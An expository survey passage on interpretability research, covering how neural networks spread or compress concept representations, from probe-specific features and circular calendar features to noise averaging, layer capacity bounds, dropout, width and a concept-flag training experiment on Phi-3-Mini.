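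| In both traces | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, the features specific to the probe supplied about 60 percent of its score, but deleting them never changed the model's next token. Even a highly accurate toxicity probe could therefore depend heavily on features the model doesn't need to choose its next token.

The two sets of features still overlapped. Deleting the shared features lowered both probes' scores more than deleting the probe-specific features, and for truthfulness the shared features accounted for nearly all of the score. The results varied between models. In Llama 3.2 1B, deleting the probe-specific features left the truthfulness score unchanged, and deleting the shared features raised the toxicity score.

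Some of the separation follows from how Palit and colleagues chose the features, because deleting features that matter to the probe and not to the next token should affect only the probe. The informative result is how much of the toxicity score such features supply. The next token is also a narrow test of what the model uses. In one of their examples, a harassment report quotes a toxic message and the model predicts the word "removed". The representation of toxicity might have no effect on that word but still influence what the model writes several sentences later.

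### Circles and curves

Some concepts need several directions even when none is redundant. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2025) found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Their interventions suggest that models use these circles for calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day comes two days after Monday. The researchers call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if it can't be split into independent features or into features that never occur together.

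A circle differs from a pair of copies because each direction holds information that the other lacks. Suppose the days of the week are equally spaced around a circle in order, with Monday at 0 degrees and each day at coordinates (cos θ, sin θ). Deleting the second coordinate makes Tuesday identical to Sunday, Wednesday to Saturday, and Thursday to Friday, so only Monday keeps a unique value. The circle is also a compact code, because it uses two directions when the averages of seven classes could differ along as many as six.

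Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* collects many other curved representations, including smooth curves for years in history and for a character's position in a line of text, and curved surfaces for colours. A curve can wind through many dimensions even though it represents one quantity. For example, the activation

h = (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ)

depends only on θ but spans four dimensions. Deleting the last two coordinates leaves enough information to recover θ exactly, so by that standard they are redundant.

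The extra dimensions may still be useful to later layers. Suppose a neuron needs to respond when θ is near zero. If it uses only the first coordinate, its response is cos θ, which is still at half its peak when θ is 60 degrees. If it adds the third coordinate, its response is cos θ + cos 2θ, which has dropped to zero by 60 degrees. The extra dimensions therefore let a linear readout distinguish nearby values of θ more sharply, although they add no information.

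Curved representations also make probe directions harder to count. In *belief manifolds and how to steer along them 1*, the hidden states form a curved surface that represents the mean and variance of the numbers a model expects. Many linear probes can cover such a surface, with each probe transferring only to nearby values. Counting those probes as separate codes would greatly overstate how many quantities the model represents.

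### Searching for subspaces without labels

Researchers can also look for whole subspaces without choosing a concept first. Huang and Hahn (2025) introduced neighbor distance minimization in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*. The method rotates the axes of the activation space and groups them into subspaces. It then adjusts the rotation to bring activations as close as possible to their nearest neighbours within each subspace.

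An example shows why this can separate two variables. Suppose a layer holds (a, b), where a and b are independent and each takes one of ten irregularly spaced values. In a sample of 50 inputs, the chance that no other input shares a given input's value of a is 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.6 percent. The same is true of b, so nearly every input has a neighbour at distance zero along each axis. Along the diagonal, the value depends on a + b, which can take up to 100 values. With 100 values, the chance of no exact match is 0.99⁴⁹, or about 61 percent, so the average distance to the nearest neighbour is larger. Minimising that distance therefore turns the axes back towards a and b.

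Huang and Hahn report that many of the subspaces they found held one kind of information across different inputs, like a variable in a program. In GPT-2, the subspaces corresponded closely to variables in known circuits.

The method depends only on how activations are arranged, so showing that a network uses a subspace still requires an intervention, such as the swaps in DAS. Minimising neighbour distances also doesn't by itself reveal copies. For the earlier layer h = (c, c), with c equal to +1 or −1, neighbours are at distance zero along either coordinate and along the diagonal. To find copies in different subspaces, a researcher would have to measure how much information the subspaces share.

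### Neurons with one main job

These methods look for directions and subspaces because many researchers believe that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this belief is mostly wrong. He examined each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and called each sign a pole. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90 percent of poles have one main job and another 7 percent have two related jobs. Neurons that seem to mix concepts have often gained their meanings in small steps. One neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself".

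Cammarata also reinterprets a well-known example of a spread-out concept, in which an image model's car feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, though researchers had thought later neurons could recover the car from it. If the report is correct, a probe that found cars in the dog neurons would be reading information that isn't part of the network's own code.

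The 90 percent figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation the researcher still examines in each neuron. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata's definition is too loose. Cammarata treats the figure as a rough guide.

Experiments that switch off neurons give firmer evidence. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations for each token in the specialised parts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent, so its predictions depend mainly on a small set of strong activations. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the features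 of sparse autoencoders, which researchers had developed as an alternative to neurons.

A small share of a large network can still be many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9 percent limit to 23 models. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. This count covers everything the model does with a token, so it doesn't measure how many neurons serve one concept.

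In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are distributed but still readable.

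The qualifier "at once" matters in this result because the same neuron can contribute to unrelated facts on different occasions. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Its function is simple to describe, and it adds only one concept on any one occasion, but deleting it could affect both facts.

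A concept can thus occupy many neurons even when each neuron has one main job. Several neurons can share the same job, and a general concept can be the sum of many narrow ones. Cammarata found that an image network with little room uses one neuron for many kinds of car, while a network with more room uses separate neurons for specific cars. Each neuron in the larger network is easier to describe, but "car" is spread over more of them. In Oskin's first layer, by contrast, about 180 units carry the same signal.

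Conversely, a concept can be easy to read even when the neurons that carry it respond to several unrelated things. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recounts a study of the Pythia models by Gurnee and colleagues (2023), who found that many neurons did this but that small combinations of them identified concepts cleanly. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes Nanda's worry that the neuron-based approach may explain what each neuron does on its own without revealing what several do together.

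The number of neurons that detect a concept does not determine how many directions the concept occupies in the residual stream. Suppose ten neurons each detect a different kind of car, and each writes a shared vector for "car" plus a vector for its own kind. Deleting one neuron removes "car" for only one kind, so the concept looks distributed across ten neurons. But if later layers detect cars only through the shared vector, and the other vectors are perpendicular to it, deleting that one direction stops those layers from detecting any car.

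## Why codes become spread out or compact

Spreading a signal over many neurons protects it from noise and damage. But a layer has limited room, and a direction that holds a second copy of one concept is less available for another. A concept can occupy many neurons while using only one direction, so these two pressures conflict less often than they seem to.

### Averaging out noise

Suppose y is +1 or −1, and each of *n* neurons produces y plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 2. Averaging the neurons leaves the signal at y and shrinks the noise to 2/√n, so the signal-to-noise ratio grows as the square root of *n*. Now suppose each neuron is just as noisy as before, but a quarter of its noise variance is common to all of them. Averaging removes only the separate part:

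| Copies | Accuracy with independent noise | Accuracy with a quarter of the variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| 4 | 84.1% | 77.5% |
| 16 | 97.7% | 82.1% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 83.8% |

With shared noise, no number of copies can raise accuracy above 84.1 percent. To see why, measure information as the squared signal-to-noise ratio. If I₀ is the information the copies would have without the shared noise, and ε is the variance of the shared noise, then

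I = I₀ / (1 + εI₀),

which never exceeds 1/ε. Here ε is 1 and I₀ is n/3.

Even with independent noise, copying a signal raises accuracy only if the activation vector can grow longer. Four neurons that each carry y at full strength form a vector twice as long as one neuron does. If the vector had to keep its original length, each copy would carry 0.5y, and the average of all four would be right 69.1 percent of the time, the same as a single neuron at full strength. Spreading the signal would still protect it against damage, because losing one of the four neurons would lower accuracy only to about 67 percent, while losing the only neuron would lower it to 50 percent.

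### Noise that copies share

*Information-limiting correlations* (2014), a theoretical study of neurons in the brain, shows that only one kind of shared noise limits information. A neuron's tuning curve gives its average response to each value of a stimulus, such as the angle of a line. Information stops growing with the number of neurons only if the noise in each pair covaries in proportion to the product of the slopes of their tuning curves. This noise changes the neurons' responses in the same pattern as a small change in the stimulus, so no decoder can tell the two apart. These correlations are probably tiny and hard to detect among those that don't limit information.

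Correlated noise between neurons can be harmless. If two neurons produce y + s and −y + s, where y is the signal and s is noise they share, subtracting the second from the first gives 2y and removes the noise completely. If their noise were independent, y would be harder to read.

Copies tend to share the harmful kind of noise because they come from the same source. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* points out that a large population of neurons can't contain more information than it receives from a smaller one. The same applies to an artificial network, where "noise" usually means interference from other concepts or ambiguity in the input. If 100 neurons copy one earlier neuron, they also copy its noise, so copying protects a signal only against noise added after the copies are made.

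Neuroscientists disagree about whether real populations reach the limit. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* (Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues, 2021) reports signs of information-limiting correlations among hundreds of neurons that responded to moving patterns. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* (Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki, 2026) reports no limit, based on recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 neurons from the primary visual cortex of each of five mice. In one mouse, the information grew as the number of neurons to the power 0.517, so doubling the neurons would add about 43 percent. Doubling the number of independent neurons would double the information, so the code is redundant, but extra neurons still help. The finding relies on extrapolating far beyond the recorded neurons, and Moosavi and colleagues note that their theory omits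 the limit on how much information the retina supplies.

### How many concepts a layer can hold

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculated how wide a layer must be to hold *m* features when at most *k* are active at once. The layer adds up one vector for each active feature,

h = z₁a₁ + … + z_m a_m,

and a linear probe bᵢ reads feature *i*. If bᵢ·aᵢ = 1, the reading is zᵢ plus interference, which is the sum of z_j(bᵢ·a_j) over the other active features. When no value of z exceeds 1 in size and every overlap bᵢ·a_j is smaller than ε/k, the interference is always smaller than ε. Random directions achieve this if the width *d* is of the order of k² log m, for a fixed ε.

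No other arrangement does much better. The table of all the overlaps bᵢ·a_j has rank at most *d*. A table with ones on the diagonal and tiny values elsewhere must have a high rank, so if *d* is too small, every large enough group of features includes a pair that overlaps noticeably. It follows by a counting argument that some probe overlaps with so many features that *k* of them together shift its reading by more than ε. The width *d* must therefore be at least of the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k), whereas a nonlinear reader needs a width of only about k log(m/k).

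The number of features active at once (*k*) matters far more than the number a layer stores (*m*), because doubling *k* quadruples k² log m, while squaring *m* only doubles it.

These formulas imply that different kinds of redundancy require very different widths. A signal copied across neurons as (c, c, …, c) lies along one direction and counts as one feature. The random directions that Garg and colleagues use already spread every feature over every neuron. Using different directions in different contexts also requires little extra width, because it adds features without making more of them active at once. If a layer holds a million features, giving each one a second direction for a second context raises k² log m by only about 5 percent. But copies that can vary separately, each with its own errors, count as separate active features. Two such copies of every concept would quadruple the required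 width.

These limits cover the worst case, but typical interference leads to a similar conclusion. In a layer of width 4,096, two random directions overlap by about 1/64, so 64 other active concepts produce interference of about √64/64 = 0.125. If one concept has four copies along separate random directions, averaging them halves this to about 0.06. But if every concept has four copies, 256 directions interfere with each reading, which raises the interference to 0.25, and averaging the four readings only brings it back to 0.125. Separate copies can therefore reduce interference for a few important concepts while increasing it for the rest, but they can't reduce it for every concept at once.

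Oskin's readable transformer seems to use the cheap arrangement in its first layer, where each signal has many copies but needs only one direction.

Garg and colleagues also prove that a concept's probe can be nearly perpendicular to the vector that represents the concept, if the vectors are long enough. A refit check can therefore succeed even when there is no second copy of the concept. When both vectors must have a length close to 1, they point in nearly the same direction.

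### Rank and smoothness in the visual cortex

*High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019) measured how many directions the brains of awake mice use to represent natural images. The variance of the *n*th principal component was roughly proportional to 1/n. Under this rule, the first ten of 1,000 components would account for 39 percent of the total variance, compared with 94 percent if the variance fell as 1/n².

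The study explains the pattern as a balance between information and smoothness. High-dimensional responses can carry more information, but if the variance falls too slowly, the code stops being smooth, meaning that a tiny change in the image can change the response drastically. We can see why by extending the earlier curve (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ) to more pairs. A small shift in θ moves the *n*th pair *n* times as fast as the first, so that pair's squared change is proportional to n² times its variance. If the variance is 1/n, the first 100 pairs contribute 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050, and the total grows without limit as we add more. If the variance is 1/n⁴, the total never exceeds 1.65. For a single angle, the variance has to fall faster than 1/n³ to keep the code smooth. Images vary in many more ways than an angle does, which brings the threshold close to 1/n, near the measured value.

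Later work disputes both the measurement and the explanation. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) finds that the variance of later components falls faster than 1/n, which makes the code substantially lower-dimensional. Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, prove that population codes can stay accurate even when they aren't smooth, and instead explain the spectrum as a trade-off between coding efficiency and energy use. However, *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* links the spectrum to robustness in artificial networks and reports an exponent close to one in macaques, although from only 166 neurons.

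The spectrum describes a whole population's responses to many images, and each component can carry different information about them. A high rank is therefore not evidence that the population encodes any one concept more than once.

### Recovering inputs from noisy activations

Having more neurons than the stimulus has dimensions can protect information from noise, even if the neurons aren't copies of each other. *Readout Representation* (Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) illustrates this with 100 model neurons that respond to a single number between 0 and 1. Each neuron responds most strongly to a different value, so the possible responses form a curve in 100-dimensional space. The researchers added noise to a response and found the nearest point on the curve, which in many cases still gave the original number. This works because random noise points mostly away from the curve. Only about a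 tenth of its length (1/√100) lies along the curve, where it could be mistaken for a different number.

The researchers also tested trained networks. For the image network VGG19, they added noise to a layer's activations and searched for an image whose activations best matched the noisy ones. In the lower layers, the recovered image closely matched the original even when the correlation between the noisy and clean activations was only 0.3, which means the clean activations accounted for 9 percent of the variance in the noisy ones. They could also recover input text almost perfectly from very noisy activations in the lower layers of the language models BERT and OPT-350m, but not in GPT-2.

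Onoo and colleagues found that layers with more dimensions generally tolerated more noise, although the relationship weakened in higher layers. Images that VGG19 classified correctly also tolerated more noise than misclassified ones, but the comparison used only eight images of each kind.

These results suggest that spreading information over many neurons helps, but they don't show how many directions each concept uses. Only a small part of random noise lies along any particular direction, so even a code that uses one direction can survive a lot of noise. The search for a matching image is also much better at extracting information than the network's next layer, so the detail it recovers may not be part of the code the network uses.

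### Memorisation and dropout

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks that do well on new examples depend less on individual units. They trained some image classifiers on correct labels and others on partly random labels, where a network can only memorise the random ones. Then they set increasing numbers of randomly chosen units to zero and measured accuracy on the training images. The networks that had memorised random labels generally lost accuracy sooner. They were also more sensitive to random noise added to all the units.

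The pattern also held without random labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled images, the five that did best on new images withstood deletions better than the five that did worst. In another set of 192 networks with various training settings, robustness to deletion had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy.

Morcos and colleagues suggest that good networks are robust to random deletions because their solutions are compact. A network that memorises has to store more, so it uses more of the layer than one that learns a simple rule, and a random deletion is more likely to hit something it needs. The experiment doesn't distinguish unused units from duplicated ones, so extra copies could also explain the robustness.

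Dropout switches off random units during training, which directly encourages a network to copy information across units. At a dropout rate of 0.3, a single unit is missing 30 percent of the time, but three copies are all missing only 2.7 percent of the time, so further copies add little protection. If a researcher later deletes 80 percent of the units, all three copies disappear 51 percent of the time. Morcos and colleagues therefore predicted that dropout would protect a network against deletion only up to about the dropout rate used in training.

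Networks that had memorised random labels lost little accuracy until the share of deleted units reached the dropout rate used in training, and then declined quickly. Networks trained on correct labels were robust well beyond the dropout rate, and about equally robust at rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. So dropout can encourage a limited number of redundant copies, but it doesn't explain most of the robustness in networks that learn real patterns. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues likewise found that the dropout rate barely affected diffused redundancy.

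Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity using its mean and variance over a batch, had a clearer effect. Networks trained with it withstood more deletions. Their units responded less selectively to single classes but carried more information about the classes overall. This looks more like a distributed code than a set of exact copies.

### Extra width

Wider networks may become redundant simply because they have more units than they need. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prunable units, which a researcher can remove with little effect on the output, from redundant units, whose activity is a linear combination of other units' activity.

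A unit can be redundant without being prunable. Suppose two units both carry the signal c, and the next layer weights them by 5.5 and −4.5, so its output is c. Removing the first unit changes the output to −4.5c. Copies protect a signal only if later layers combine them in a way that still works when one is lost. A unit can also carry unique information and still be prunable if later layers don't use it.

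Casper and colleagues trained networks at widths from a quarter to four times the standard. They measured prunability as the number of random units they could delete before 20 percent of the predicted labels changed. They measured redundancy as the number of units in a layer minus the number of principal components that accounted for 95 percent of its variance. In ImageNet networks, doubling the width multiplied the number of prunable units by 3.15 to 3.86 and the number of redundant units by 1.79 to 2.20. In nearly all of their experiments, at least one of the two numbers more than doubled.

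In otherwise identical networks, small initial weights tended to produce more prunable units as width increased, and larger ones more redundant units. Dropout, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and altered training images had modest effects on these trends. Both kinds of unit also increased with width in networks trained on random labels, so they don't depend on the network learning a real pattern.

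These findings suggest that spare capacity is a cause of redundancy, even when copying has no benefit. They also fit the capacity argument, because units redundant by this measure add almost no new directions. Wider networks also used more directions, but in most cases the number of directions grew more slowly than the number of redundant units.

### Training a model to use concept flags

If redundancy persists partly because nothing removes it, giving a network a better source for a concept might weaken its other representations of that concept. Ye and Cui (2026) tested this in *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, using Phi-3-Mini, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and a residual stream of 3,072 coordinates. They reserved 16 of these coordinates as flags for five concepts: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. Each concept had one to four coordinates,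 which were meant to be high when the model needed that concept to write its answer and zero otherwise.

The training had two stages and used about 100 million tokens of synthetic text.

1. The researchers wrote the correct values into the flags at every layer while the model learned to predict text.
2. They stopped supplying the values and added a penalty for the squared difference between each flag's value and its target, with a weight that increased over time.

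In the first stage, the model learned to use the flags. In the second, it had to produce them itself, which it did reliably from about the fifth of its 32 layers onwards.

To test whether the model used the flags, Ye and Cui overwrote them at every layer. Prompted for a funny story with the flags for animals and dogs on, the model wrote about a dog. With animals on and dogs off, it wrote about an owl and a squirrel. When prompted for its favourite animal with animals off and food on, it wrote about cooking instead. These examples are strong evidence that the flags can control what the model writes, even against the prompt. But because Ye and Cui overwrote the flags at every layer, later layers could not correct them.

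They then trained linear probes on the tenth layer to see how well the rest of the residual stream represented each concept. The probes used all 3,072 coordinates in the original model but only the 3,056 outside the flags in the trained model. Finance, which had no flag, was the control.

| Concept | Original model | Trained model, without flags | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 97.5% | 93.2% | −4.3 |
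| Food | 84.0% | 74.6% | −9.4 |
| Animals | 82.0% | 72.2% | −9.8 |
| Cats | 77.8% | 59.7% | −18.1 |
| Dogs | 70.2% | 59.9% | −10.3 |
| Average of the five | 82.3% | 71.9% | −10.4 |
| Finance (control) | 87.0% | 85.4% | −1.6 |

Ye and Cui conclude that the model moved information into the flags and eroded its older representations, because redundant copies waste space. The larger drops for the flagged concepts suggest that their representations in the rest of the stream became less clear. But the older representations had not disappeared, since the probes' average accuracy was still 71.9 percent. If each concept were present in half of the texts, the probes would have kept about two thirds of their original advantage over guessing.

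The comparison is also uneven, as Ye and Cui acknowledge, because only the trained model was probed without the flags. Leaving out 16 ordinary coordinates would probably have changed the original model's scores very little, but this was not checked. The missing coordinates held no flag for finance, so that control measures the general effect of training, not the effect of withholding a concept's best source. The table therefore shows how much was readable outside the flags, not how much the whole layer contained.

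The drop also doesn't show that the model needed the space. Once the flags supplied a concept, training may have stopped maintaining the older representation, which could then have drifted without anything else using its space. Ye and Cui argue that space is scarce because larger sets of flags raised perplexity on ordinary text, from 11.04 to 11.16 with 16 reserved coordinates, 12.04 with 64 and 12.22 with 128. Some of this increase could come from training on synthetic text, which could be checked by training a model on the same text without flags. Oskin's decorrelation penalty also removed copies without hurting predictions, which suggests that copies can be unnecessary even when a model has room for them.

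The experiment is consistent with the benefits of spreading a signal. The first stage supplied perfectly accurate flags, and the researchers never randomly removed them during training, so a backup would have been of little use. If the flags were switched off at random during training, a backup would be useful, and the older representations might survive.
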